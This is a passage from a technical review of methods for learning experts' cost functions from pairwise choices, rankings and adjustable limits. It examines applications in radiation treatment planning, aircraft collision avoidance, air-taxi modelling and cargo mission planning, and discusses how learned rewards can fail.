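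In simulations, Active-MoSH did worse without the inferred rankings, so the rankings seem to help on average. But the simulated users already knew their ideal plan and moved the settings by fixed rules based on it. A real expert doesn't know the ideal plan beforehand and may move a limit for many other reasons.

To choose the next set of plans, the system draws many combinations of weights, targets and limits from the posterior and looks for the best plan for each. It then keeps a small subset that includes a nearly optimal plan for any weights. This subset resembles the regret-based sets of Botros and colleagues, but the search concentrates on the region that the expert's settings indicate. Because each plan can be slow to compute, a Gaussian process predicts the features of plans that the system hasn't tried yet.

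A second component, C-MoSH, looks for alternatives the expert may have overlooked. It slightly relaxes one strict limit and searches for a plan that improves on her current best in another feature while staying within the other limits. For example, a walker who wants few crossings but refuses to go further than 700 metres would settle on a 603-metre route with five crossings. Relaxing her limit by three metres would reveal a 703-metre route with four. C-MoSH checks only small changes to the limits, so a better plan may exist even if it finds none.

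In four simulated problems, Active-MoSH often found better plans than pairwise choices or rankings in the same number of rounds. Chen and colleagues repeated two of these tests with a limit on effort. They counted adjusting a setting as three pairwise choices because it took people about three times as long. In the design of a simple structure, pairwise choices and Active-MoSH without the extra check both reached 97 percent of the best possible score. In brachytherapy with two features, Active-MoSH reached 97 percent and pairwise choices reached 77 percent.

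### Choosing magazine covers

Chen and colleagues then recruited 21 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The participants chose AI-generated images of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama for the cover of an educational magazine. The images varied in realism and in how vivid their colours were, and a written brief described the balance to aim for. The participants used pairwise choices, full rankings, partial rankings, and Active-MoSH with the extra check, in random order. The table shows their average ratings out of 5 and the average time per answer.

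| | Active-MoSH | Pairwise choice | Partial ranking | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.50 | 3.83 | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Ability to express preferences | 4.25 | 3.20 | 3.58 | 2.58 |
| Mental effort (lower is better) | 3.75 | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Seconds per answer | 9.7 | 2.8 | 16.7 | 11.5 |

People trusted Active-MoSH more than pairwise choices but found it significantly more demanding. They rated full rankings as the least demanding, even though these took four times as long as pairwise choices.

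After two rounds, Active-MoSH had also shown people better images for the brief than pairwise choices had (p = 0.05 after adjusting for multiple tests). But two of its rounds took about 19 seconds, enough time for seven pairwise choices, and its users could see more than two images per round. The result therefore shows an advantage per round but doesn't establish one per minute.

Chen and colleagues also tried to measure confidence from behaviour. They divided the round number at which a person first saw a good image by the round number at which she stopped, assuming that confident people stop soon after finding something good. This ratio averaged 0.80 with the check for overlooked alternatives and 0.62 without it (p = 0.04).

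A higher ratio could mean either that people were more confident or that they took longer to find a good image. Someone who sees a good image in round 1 and stops in round 3 scores 0.33, while someone who sees one in round 8 and stops in round 10 scores 0.80, although both continued for two more rounds. The trust ratings are better evidence because they come from asking people directly.

### Planning radiation treatment in 30 minutes

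Clinicians plan brachytherapy while the patient is under anaesthetic, so they need to work quickly. In *ALMo*, Chen, Dullerud and colleagues (2026) built a planning tool in which clinicians adjust the same kind of targets and limits with sliders. For each of 20 past cases, the tool produced three plans, and a clinician graded the one closest to what they wanted. Thirteen of the graded plans were better than the plan the patient had received, and the other seven had minor deficiencies.

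In five more cases, the researchers moved the sliders themselves and took an average of 17.6 minutes per case. Planning normally takes 30 to 90 minutes, but that figure comes from other studies, and the researchers should be quick at using a tool they built.

The Active-MoSH trial used three other past cases and one expert, who had 30 minutes per case to find a plan comparable to the one clinicians had approved. The score covered six features: how much of the tumour received the full dose, and the doses to the bladder, rectum, bowel, cervix and mucosa. Chen and colleagues rescaled each feature from 0 to 1, with higher being better, and divided it by the approved plan's value. The final score was the average of these six ratios, so a plan identical to the approved one would score 1.

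The expert's plans scored 1.11 on average with Active-MoSH, 0.82 with full rankings, and 0.80 with either partial rankings or pairwise choices. In one case, the approved plan covered 95.6 percent of the tumour and gave the bladder 457.8 centigrays. The expert found a plan with 96.0 percent coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 centigrays using Active-MoSH, but had trouble finding anything better than 89.0 percent and 556.3 centigrays using pairwise choices.

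The differences are large, and the scores varied little across the three cases. But the results all come from one clinician, who knew which method was in use. Another clinician might be quicker with pairwise choices or find the sliders confusing, as some of the people choosing magazine covers may have.

The score also doesn't measure what the expert wanted. It gives all six features equal weight, although a clinician might care far more about the tumour than about the bowel. Dividing by the approved plan's value can also exaggerate a single improvement. If the approved plan has a rescaled value of 0.2 on one feature and the new plan has 0.4, the ratio is 2, and the new plan scores 1.17 even if the other five features are unchanged. The expert might therefore consider a plan that scores 1.11 only slightly better than the approved one, or even worse.

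The scores of 0.80 are harder to dismiss, at least in the case with detailed results, because less coverage of the tumour and a higher dose to the bladder are both bad, whatever the weights. But these faults may have little to do with how much information a pairwise choice provides. With Active-MoSH, the expert could rule out low coverage by moving one slider. Chen and colleagues give a minimum coverage of 90 percent as an example of a strict limit. A pairwise program with that limit built in would never have offered the plan with 89 percent.

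Active-MoSH also shows several plans at once and selects them with its own method. In a simulation on one artificial problem, using that method improved the results from both pairwise choices and rankings, although Active-MoSH with the extra check still did better than either. Some of the difference in the brachytherapy trial may therefore come from which plans the expert saw.

The trial is good evidence that one expert found better plans in half an hour with the complete system. To test whether adjusting limits also teaches a program more about an expert's cost function, researchers would have to give the pairwise program the same limits and method of selecting plans. They could then use each learned cost function to plan for new patients and ask several clinicians to pick the better plan, without telling them which method produced which.

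## Three applications in aviation

Three teams have used these methods in aviation. One had to decide how readily a collision avoidance system should alert pilots, another wanted to predict how air taxis will land, and the third planned cargo missions.

| | Collision avoidance | Air-taxi landings | Cargo missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Aviation authorities, vendors and pilots' associations | None; a formula gave the answers | Mission planners |
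| Options compared | Designs of the whole system | Sets of simulated landings | Mission plans |
| What the program learned | 12 weights | Three penalties | The order of four features, with exceptions |
| Human answers in the reported tests | Yes, but without a control run | No | For one mission only |

### Collision avoidance

Large aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. It follows a long list of hand-written rules and has produced too many unnecessary alerts as air traffic has increased. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the cost of each possible instruction in a large table and gives the one with the lowest cost, as Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

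An optimization program computes this table from a set of penalties. The penalty is large for a near collision, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, and smaller for instructing the pilots or reversing an earlier instruction. If the penalty for instructions is too low, near collisions become rarer, but the pilots may get so many alerts that the system is no longer useful. Somebody therefore has to decide how many extra alerts are acceptable to avoid one near collision.

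*Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software* (Lepird, 2015) describes how the developers learned this trade-off from experts. Lepird also published the method that year with Owen and Kochenderfer. The developers varied the eight most important penalties and measured each design on twelve features. Simulating one design took 20 to 25 minutes on a large computer cluster, so they used a Gaussian process to predict which penalty values to try next. This search required a single score for each design. To compute it, Lepird divided each feature by a target value, squared the result, put it through an exponential function and took a weighted sum of the twelve numbers. The experts' choices determined the weights.

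Unlike the logistic model, Lepird's choice model assumes that the expert's weights vary from one question to the next and that she applies them without error. Suppose the Amsterdam walker's w has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 30. She picks [603, 5] over [703, 4] whenever w is below 100, which is 95 percent of the time. She never picks the dominated route [650, 6] over [586, 6], although she could under the logistic model.

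With several weights, the chance that the expert picks the better design should depend on the average difference in score divided by its standard deviation. The formula printed in the thesis divides by the variance instead, so doubling every difference between two designs would make the expert less likely to pick the better one. If the software used the same formula, it gave too much weight to choices between similar designs.

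Lepird first tested the method on simulated experts, using three weights and 100 random designs. Choosing questions by information gain worked better than choosing them at random, whether or not the experts made mistakes. When they made mistakes, a linear program was little better than guessing. Another strategy always compared the best design so far with the one most likely to beat it. It learned the weights more slowly than random questions, because a choice between two worse designs can be more informative. Zintgraf and colleagues used a similar strategy, but only to find one good setting.

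A small trial then used an expert's choices to balance near collisions against alerts. The initial weights were 0.99 for near collisions and 0.01 for alerts. After the program had tried 50 designs, several comparisons changed the weights to 0.51 and 0.49. The next 50 designs suited the expert better than 50 produced with the old weights, which had put too much emphasis on safety. Each weight applies to a feature measured against its own target, so the new weights don't mean that an alert is almost as bad as a near collision.

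### Five designs and twelve weights

For the full system, the developers set the twelve weights by intuition and ran the search for several weeks. They then showed five of the best designs to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the European research project SESAR, potential vendors and pilots' associations. Lepird does not give the number of questions, but five designs allow only ten different pairs.

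The groups also commented that features 1 and 2 of the designs were better than expected and that they wanted features 3 and 4 improved, at the expense of 1 and 2 if necessary. Feature 12 also needed improvement. The thesis does not name the features, to avoid exposing the sponsor's priorities to public criticism. The table shows eight of them.

| Feature | Weight before | Weight after | Change in the feature's average value |
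|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | Less than 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | Less than 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | −6% |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | −8% |
| 6 | 0.018 | 0.119 | +3% |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.037 | +9% |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.050 | −90% |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | −3% |

The new weights agree with the comments. Before the elicitation, the combined weight of features 1 and 2 was almost twice that of features 3 and 4. Afterwards, it was only about 70 percent of that of features 3 and 4. However, the comments and the choices came from the same people, so this agreement shows only that the program inferred sensible weights from the choices.

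The weight of feature 6 rose almost sevenfold, although nobody mentions it in the reported comments. The preferred designs may have happened to do well on that feature. Twelve weights have eleven unknown ratios, but ranking five designs without ties picks one of only 120 possible orders, which provides less than 7 bits of information. The result therefore depends heavily on the prior, which Lepird centred on the intuitive weights.

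The program also combined the choices as if one expert had made them all. If pilots and vendors disagreed, the model would treat the disagreement as variation in one person's weights, and the resulting compromise might not match anyone's priorities.

Features 3, 4 and 12 fell in the second search, which is an improvement because lower values are better. But that search continued from where the first had stopped, so some improvement was likely with any reasonable weights. Lepird acknowledges this and says the developers lacked the resources for a control run with the old weights. Feature 11 fell by 90 percent even though its weight had halved, so the new weights cannot fully explain the changes.

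The sponsors were satisfied with the new designs. The developers repeated the procedure several times with similar success, though Lepird describes these results as anecdotes rather than data. According to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues, tuning ACAS X took 15 months. Test flights with 279 planned encounters and a nine-month trial in normal operations also led to changes, so the experts' weights guided the search but did not determine the final design.

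Better weights can't produce a good design if all the available ones are poor. Lepird found this with traffic alerts, the milder warnings that tell pilots about nearby aircraft before any instruction to climb or descend. The developers could test these alerts quickly by reusing stored simulations, so Lepird computed the Pareto front directly. To issue as few alerts as TCAS, ACAS X would have had to triple the number of instructions that came without an alert at least six seconds earlier. Asking experts to choose among these designs would have found only the least bad one. Changing the rule that triggers the alerts improved them on every measure.

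### Air-taxi landings

Engineers test collision avoidance systems in simulated encounters, so they need a realistic model of how each type of aircraft flies. For conventional aircraft, the model came from nine months of US radar data with almost 400,000 encounters. No such data existed for air taxis, small aircraft meant for short trips over cities, because nobody was operating them yet.

*Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences* (Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer, 2019) proposed asking an expert which simulated landings look more realistic. The learned cost function therefore describes how she expects air taxis to fly, which may not be how she wants them to fly.

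The function has five terms. Katz and colleagues fixed two of them, a large reward for landing and a small penalty for flying backwards. The expert's answers determine the penalties for acceleration, for jerk (a change in acceleration) and for speed close to the ground. The last penalty is based on speed divided by height and applies only below 50 feet, so the penalty for a given speed is ten times as large at 4 feet as at 40. The three weights must add up to 1, which leaves two unknowns. Because of the fixed reward, every simulated aircraft lands, and the expert doesn't have to answer questions to establish that air taxis should land.

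The model has to be realistic from many starting points, which a single landing can't show. Each question therefore compares two sets of landings:

1. The program takes two sets of weights from its sample of the posterior.
2. For each, it computes a policy, a rule that gives the best acceleration for every combination of height, speed and previous action.
3. It draws random starting points and simulates landings from the same points under both policies.
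4. The expert picks the more realistic set, and the program updates the weights using the average reward of each set.

Katz and colleagues tried two ways to choose the weights in the first step. The better one selected two sets of weights that were both probable and far apart. When distance counted too little in the selection, the landings looked too similar and the program learned slowly.

The reported tests used a preset reward function instead of an expert to answer the questions, and the estimates came close to its weights after about 40 questions. Katz and colleagues estimate that answering that many would take an expert roughly 15 minutes. But computing each question took up to 15 seconds, or up to ten minutes for all 40, which would leave only seven or eight seconds per answer. The people who compared pairs of robot clips for Lyu and colleagues took 12 to 16 seconds per answer, and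 at that speed the session would last 18 to 21 minutes. Forty questions is also about twice the number at which survey researchers start to worry about errors and dropouts.

Katz and colleagues then made some of the answers wrong at random. The last column shows the most information an answer can carry at each error rate.

| Wrong answers | Effect on learning | Limit per answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
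| 10% | Very little | 0.53 |
| 20% | Slower, but close to the true weights after about 40 questions | 0.28 |
| 30% | The estimate no longer approached the true weights | 0.12 |

The program would need more than four times as many answers to get the same information at an error rate of 30 percent as at 10 percent. The logistic choice model probably made the problem worse. The simulated expert was equally likely to be wrong on easy and hard questions, but the model assigns a very low probability to a wrong answer on an easy question, so such an answer moves the estimate a long way.

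Katz and colleagues consider the test conservative because a real expert would make most of her mistakes when the two sets look alike. But random errors partly cancel out, and hers may not if, for example, smooth landings always look more realistic to her than they are. The results are also averages of only five runs.

The finished model also includes some randomness that the expert never judges. The expert compares landings that are each optimal under some set of weights, but real aircraft don't all fly optimally, so the model chooses accelerations at random, with better ones more likely. A separate setting determines how much the landings vary, and the expert's answers do not affect it. Katz and colleagues suggest showing this variation in future questions.

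### Ranking four cargo plans

The cargo project, LEAP (Learning Expertise from Air-Mission Planners), started with an existing planner, the Global Mission Scheduler (GMS). GMS finds feasible missions but does not account for what an experienced human planner would prefer. Yaman and colleagues wanted to learn these preferences with few questions and steer GMS towards them without changing its code, because changing software that critical operations depend on can be impractical or too expensive.

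In one example, an aircraft collects cargo in Norfolk, Virginia, delivers it to Djibouti and returns home empty. GMS produced four plans with different stops for fuel and rest. An augmented crew can fly longer without stopping.

| Plan | Hours late | Crew | Rest stops | Flying hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Augmented | Reasonable | 41 |
| 2 | 2 | Augmented | Preferred | 42 |
| 3 | 0 | Augmented | Reasonable | 43 |
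| 4 | 4 | Basic | Undesirable | 44 |

LEAP first used a lexicographic model, in which later features only break ties, and learned the order of the features with an algorithm called CHARM. CHARM starts by giving every feature rank 1. For each pair of plans, it keeps only the best-ranked features among those on which the plans differ. Each of these counts as one vote for the plan that is better on it. If the vote picks the wrong plan, CHARM lowers the rank of the features that supported that plan. It repeats this over all the pairs until the ranks stop changing.

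Suppose an expert cares most about rest stops, then lateness, then a basic crew and finally flying hours. She ranks the plans 2, 3, 1, 4. If a tied vote counts as a wrong prediction, CHARM learns from her six pairwise choices as follows:

| Her choice | Votes for it | Votes against it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 over 3 | Rest, hours | Lateness | None |
| 2 over 1 | Rest | Lateness, hours | Lateness and hours fall to rank 2 |
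| 2 over 4 | Rest | Crew | Crew falls to rank 2 |
| 3 over 1 | Lateness | Hours | Hours fall to rank 3 |
| 3 over 4 | Rest | None | None |
| 1 over 4 | Rest | None | None |

A second pass leaves the ranking unchanged. CHARM correctly puts rest stops first and lateness above flying hours. It also puts crew type level with lateness, but her choices show only that crew type is not her top priority. To find crew type's exact place, CHARM would need her to choose between plans that differ in other ways. Yaman, Walsh and colleagues found in earlier work that voting among several possible orders predicts choices better than using only one.

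CHARM is certain to find a correct order only if the answers contain no errors or ties. Yaman and colleagues assumed that the experts' choices were consistent. Suppose this expert mistakenly picks plan 1 over plan 2, but still picks 2 over 3 and 3 over 1. No order of the features can produce all three choices, and CHARM cannot identify which one was the mistake.

### Exceptions and thresholds

The experts found a strict order too inflexible. An expert might generally consider flying time more important than lateness, but not want to delay the cargo by more than 24 hours to save less than half an hour of flying. LEAP therefore added *trade-off trees*, which check conditions of this kind before deciding whether to ignore the most important feature.

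LEAP learned the trees from the expert's corrections. It showed her a ranked list of plans and recorded an exception when she moved up a plan that was worse on the top feature but better on the second. For each exception, it stored the better value of each feature and the size of each difference. C4.5, a standard decision-tree algorithm, then looked for the conditions under which she made exceptions. Yaman and colleagues considered only the top two features because their sessions with the expert suggested that this trade-off mattered most.

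C4.5 can place a threshold only at values that appear in its data. If the recorded exceptions involved delays of 20 and 30 hours, it could not find a threshold of 24. More comparisons could have narrowed the range, but finding a delay to the nearest hour between 0 and 72 takes six or seven error-free answers, and there are usually two thresholds to find. In the researchers' experience, experts already had a value in mind and would find so many questions frustrating. LEAP therefore displayed the tree and let the expert change the numbers.

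This saves time, but her number may not match what she would choose between actual plans. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, a paper from November 2026, notes that stated preferences omit trade-offs that concrete options reveal. It compares showing plans with asking about preferences, using the same amount of feedback for each. LEAP could combine the two by asking for the threshold, then showing her one pair of plans just above it and one just below.

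Trade-off trees can also make preferences circular, like the walker's 20-metre threshold. Suppose the expert follows the half-hour rule, and three plans are the same apart from flying time and lateness:

| Plan | Flying hours | Hours late |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0 | 30 |
| B | 40.2 | 15 |
| C | 40.4 | 0 |

A beats B and B beats C because, in each pair, the shorter flight arrives only 15 hours later. But C beats A because A's flight is less than half an hour shorter and arrives 30 hours later. LEAP ranks plans by how many others they beat and breaks ties with the original order. Each plan beats one other, so all three tie and LEAP would put A first, even though the expert made her exception to avoid delays like this.

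### Steering an unmodified planner

GMS looks for the route that takes the least total time, and it adds a time penalty for resting at less favoured bases. LEAP influences it only through its inputs and settings:

- To reduce lateness, LEAP requires the aircraft to land by the due date. If GMS finds no plan, LEAP relaxes the limit six hours at a time.
- To get the preferred type of crew, it specifies that type and switches only if no plan exists.
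- To improve the rest stops, it lowers the time penalty at the best bases.
- To shorten the flying time, it sets the time penalty at every base to zero.

The last two conflict because they change the same penalties, so LEAP can combine at most three of the four. It then ranks the plans with the learned preferences. Since GMS never minimizes a learned cost function, it may miss a plan the expert would prefer.

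Yaman and colleagues tested this with five missions and all 24 possible orders of the four features. For each order, they adjusted GMS for the top feature only. They then took up to ten plans each from LEAP and the ordinary GMS and ranked them together. In three missions, a LEAP plan always ranked first, sometimes tied with a GMS plan. The other two missions had so few feasible plans that LEAP found different ones from GMS only when flying time came first. LEAP had its largest advantage when flying time came first, and often had none when rest stops did, because GMS already favours good rest stops.

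No expert answered any questions in this test. The computer used the same order to steer the planner and to judge the results, so the test shows that the adjustments work but provides no evidence that CHARM can identify an expert's priorities. Yaman and colleagues also mention in-person evaluations with experts, but omit the detailed results for lack of space.

One further experiment did use an expert's answers. On a mission with many feasible plans, adjusting several settings at once improved the results for most orders of priority, but not when flying time came first. In that case, the strict order favoured plans that saved a few minutes of flying but arrived days late. When Yaman and colleagues reranked the same plans with a trade-off tree from a session with their expert, more balanced plans moved to the top. This shows that the tree can correct an obvious fault in the strict order, though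 the evidence comes from a single mission.

A test should also measure the features that nobody asked to improve. *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning with RAG-based Memory and Multi-modal Coach Agent*, published in July 2026, does this for flight plans written by language models. When a user asks for a shorter route, fewer waypoints or more clearance from obstacles, the paper measures all three. More clearance, for instance, can make the route longer. The same check on LEAP's flying-time setting would have revealed the long delays before an expert objected to them.

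### Preparing the features

The three projects needed very different amounts of information from the answers. The collision avoidance experts compared at most ten different pairs to determine eleven ratios, while the air-taxi program asked 40 questions about two ratios. LEAP had to distinguish only 24 possible orders, which takes 4.6 bits of information, until its experts needed exceptions. A short session is therefore realistic only if someone has already reduced the problem to a few unknowns.

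That preparation itself required expert knowledge. Katz and colleagues added the penalty for flying backwards after simulated air taxis in early tests slowed so much that they reversed. They also had to rescale the features so that the average reward of a set of landings reflected the intended trade-offs. For LEAP, Yaman and colleagues designed each adjustment to GMS by hand, and found this the most challenging part of the project.

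It can even be unclear which value of a feature is better. In one of LEAP's examples a basic crew is better, but in another an augmented crew seems to be better. If augmented is better, all three other plans dominate plan 4, so three of the six comparisons would provide no information about the expert's priorities.

Katz and colleagues concluded that finding good features remains difficult. A follow-up, *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), used a neural network to learn one extra feature from the comparisons. In a driving task, adding this feature improved predictions of users' choices over the hand-written features alone, and the learned feature differed from user to user. However, an expert can't easily check a feature that has no name, and training the network uses answers that could otherwise help estimate the weights.

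Another option is to start with a long list of features and have the program work out which ones matter. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defined 30 features for three flying tasks, in consultation with aerospace engineers. Simulated experts chose between plans using formulas that contained only features from the list, so the study could not show what happens when the engineers leave out a feature that matters.

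Experts can also shorten the list themselves. *Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements*, from June 2026, advises analysts to list every quality that could matter to a mission, such as reliability, survivability and modularity. Three to seven experts then repeatedly pick the most and least important from small groups of these qualities, and a statistical model turns their answers into weights.

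The survey is a quick way to find which features to keep, but its weights, like other ratings of importance, ignore how much the available designs differ on each feature. It would be safer to use the survey only to select the features, and to set their weights by asking the experts to compare complete plans.

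## How a learned cost function fails and how it is tested

A learned cost function can match nearly all of an expert's choices and still produce a bad plan. Sometimes this happens because the feature list is incomplete, but it can also happen with a complete list.

### Missing features

Suppose the Amsterdam walker's true cost is metres + 50 × crossings + 60 × steep kerbs, and the program doesn't measure kerbs. If every crossing near her home has one steep kerb, her choices match those of a walker with w = 110, and the program correctly sends her along [703, 4]. After the city lowers the kerbs, her best route is [603, 5], but the program keeps recommending the longer one because its weight for crossings still includes the cost of the steep kerbs.

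If only some crossings had steep kerbs, she would accept a detour to avoid a crossing in one place and refuse the same detour in another. The program would treat this as carelessness, and if it also estimated β, it would lower its estimate. More answers of the same kind wouldn't correct either error. But repeating the questions would give a clue that she isn't being careless, because she would give the same contradictory answers again.

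Some methods try to learn the missing feature from the comparisons. In their driving study, Katz and colleagues did this by adding a neural network to the weighted sum. The network took as inputs the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from another car. The program first estimated the weights of four hand-written features, then trained the network and the weights together so that the preferred trajectory in each pair would get the higher reward.

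Each of 15 licensed drivers answered 100 questions for this purpose and 75 more as a test. The extra feature improved the predictions for 14 of them, by 2 to 21 percent. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-written features already predicted best. For the other 14, the planned trajectories were safe and differed more between drivers than before.

However, the network can only use the inputs it receives, which included the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind. When the researchers added this information, the learned feature showed that the first driver preferred to be in front. A hundred answers is also far more than most experts would give.

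A feature on the list of candidates can still have the wrong weight because the expert paid no attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that states in words the preferences it has inferred from demonstrations, so that people can correct them with new demonstrations. Merker and colleagues instead ask comparison questions about the neglected features, but they assume that the list already contains them.

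### When the planner exploits errors

A planner looks for the plan with the lowest estimated cost, so it tends to find plans whose cost the program has underestimated. Suppose 1,000 routes all truly cost 1,000 metres, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 50 metres. The lowest estimate will be about 838 metres on average, compared with about 923 metres if there were only ten routes. Searching more routes therefore lowers the estimated cost of the chosen route without lowering its true cost.

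Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show how serious this can be even with plenty of data. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they trained a neural network on 52,326 comparisons answered by a formula, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| Task | Unseen choices predicted | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
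|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the bad behaviour scored higher than the good behaviour under the learned reward, so the fault lay in the reward, not the robot's training.

In nearly all the training examples for the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, which worked as long as the spoon stayed in front. But the signed difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot got its highest reward for moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The network had predicted unseen choices well because the spoon also came from the front in those examples.

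A weighted sum can fail in the same way if one of its features is a signed difference. It has fewer ways to fail than a neural network, but a long feature list adds more, so including every feature that might matter is a risky way to avoid missing one. In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the size of the robot's actions. The network also received joint angles and speeds, and it learned to reward a robot that folded its arm and spun. Removing these irrelevant inputs drastically improved the robot's performance, and the more of them remained, the worse it did.

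A better remedy is to show the expert the optimized plan and ask her to compare it with the best plan she has seen so far. A nurse would reject the spoon behind the head, and her answer would correct the part of the reward that the planner had relied on. The program can then update the function, optimize again and repeat until she accepts the result. Tien and colleagues also point to interactive questioning as a remedy. Asking about more random plans is much less effective, since few of them would contain the same mistake.

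In the air-taxi project, Katz and colleagues showed only landings that were optimal under some plausible set of weights. Questions built this way tend to be more sensible. In the driving study, by contrast, a search for the most informative pair produced a choice between a car that repeatedly crashed into another and one that left the road and drove backwards.

The expert can reject a plan only for faults she notices, and she can't review every plan if the software makes hundreds. Developers can restrict the planner to plans whose features are similar to those of plans she has judged, but it may then miss a better plan.

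### Preferences that form during the questions

All these methods assume the expert's cost function exists before the first question, which psychologists have found reasons to doubt. In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic described an experiment with two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost much more. About two-thirds of the people who chose between them took the one that saved more lives. Other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Nearly all of these figures implied that the cheaper programme was better.

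Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had reported a similar reversal with bets in 1971. Many people chose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, but put a higher price on the unlikely one. The surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed suggest weights can also shift while the form of the question stays the same. Adding a third option can change which of the other two people choose. People therefore seem to construct their preferences partly while answering, influenced by the question. The walker may never have weighed metres against crossings before the program asked her to choose.

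One reply is that a cost function can usefully summarize her choices even if it didn't exist before she made them. For planning, the function only has to predict the choices she would make after some thought and lead to routes she is happy with. If she had no settled view at first, a series of concrete comparisons may even be a good way to form one.

This reply is less convincing when two ways of asking give two different summaries. Suppose the walker's choices put her w at 120, but her answers put it at 60 when she is asked to fill in the length that would make two routes equally good. Neither number is obviously her real preference. The best route is [703, 4] if w is 120 and [603, 5] if w is 60. Under either estimate, the cost of [603, 5] is at most 20 metres above that of the best route, while the cost of [703, 4] could be 40 metres above it. The program can therefore recommend [603, 5]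 without deciding which w is right. If the two estimates led to very different costs, it would be better to show her both routes and let her choose.

### Several experts

A program that fits a single cost function to several experts' answers, as in the collision avoidance project, treats their disagreement as one person's inconsistency. Suppose two walkers with w = 10 and w = 300 answer equally often, each with β = 0.01. When the program offers [568, 8] and [1335, 2], the first walker almost always takes the short route and the second almost always takes the long one, so the answers split evenly. The answers also split almost evenly between [603, 5] and [928, 3]. The program would infer a single walker with a w of about 150 who chooses almost at random, although both walkers are very consistent on these questions.

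The single function would rank [703, 4] first, which is 99 metres worse than the first walker's best route and 75 metres worse than the second's. That is the best compromise if they have to walk together. Otherwise each should take her own best route, but the single function does not show this option. The collision-avoidance experts did need one design for everybody, but separate estimates could still have shown what each group would give up under the compromise.

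The simplest remedy is to record who gave each answer and fit a function for each person. But this leaves fewer answers per function, and one person can also have more than one set of priorities, such as a cautious driver who is sometimes in a hurry. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, therefore learn several functions from answers without names. Their model assumes a certain number of experts, each with her own weights and her own share of the answers:

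P(ranking) = share₁ × P(ranking if expert 1 gave it) + share₂ × P(ranking if expert 2 gave it) + …

Each term uses the Plackett–Luce model, and Bayes' rule updates the weights and shares together.

The method needs rankings because pairwise choices may not separate the experts. Suppose half the answers to one question favour a detour that avoids a crossing, and half the answers to another favour a detour that avoids a flight of steps. These answers could come from one expert who dislikes both crossings and steps and another who minds neither, or from one who dislikes only crossings and another who dislikes only steps. A ranking of all these routes would show which opinions belong to the same person. More pairwise questions could settle this example, but Myers and colleagues cite theoretical work which implies that pairwise choices can't separate every mixture of experts.

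Rankings of K plans are enough for M experts, apart from exceptional cases, if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Six plans are therefore enough for two experts, and eight are enough for up to six. This guarantee assumes an unlimited number of rankings from people who follow the model.

Myers and colleagues simulated 100 pairs of experts. The error of the two-expert model fell over 15 rankings, while a single-expert model hardly learned anything. They then had 26 people, working in pairs, rank videos of a robot putting a banana on one of three shelves. The program received no record of which person gave each ranking. Questions chosen by information gain needed about 10 percent fewer rankings to match the accuracy that random questions reached by the end. In a lunar lander study with 24 people, they needed about 35 percent fewer.

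The questions are demanding, since sorting six plans can take ten pairwise comparisons. The number of experts must also be known beforehand, although Myers and colleagues suggest trying several numbers and comparing the fit. An organization that knows which planner gave each answer would usually do better to use that information.

### What comparisons can identify

Even one expert with a stable cost function may have priorities that no number of comparisons could reveal. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies what a program can learn from an expert who has several objectives and compares whole trajectories in pairs. She can prefer either one, call them equally good or call them incomparable, meaning that each has advantages she can't weigh against the other's.

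Being incomparable is different from being equally good. If the walker thinks [603, 5] and [928, 3] are equally good, shortening the second route by ten metres should make her prefer it, but if she finds them incomparable, she probably still won't prefer either route.

In the model, the utility of a trajectory is a list of numbers, one for each objective, with higher being better. A preference becomes more likely as the difference in the total grows. Incomparability becomes more likely as the differences on the separate objectives spread further apart, measured by their standard deviation. The identification result rests on these assumptions:

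- The expert's answers follow this model, and the program knows how many objectives she has.
- Each objective is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights.
- The comparisons are varied enough. With k features, they must include at least k(k + 1)/2 different combinations of feature differences, which is 36 for eight features. At least one combination must also appear at two different sizes.
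- The program knows the exact probability of every answer, which in practice would take an unlimited number of them.

Drago and colleagues prove that the program can then recover the total utility of every trajectory, including those the expert never saw. It can't fully recover the separate objectives. With two objectives, it can't determine which is which or how large the conflict between them is, because stronger conflict has the same effect as greater sensitivity to conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives would produce the same answers.

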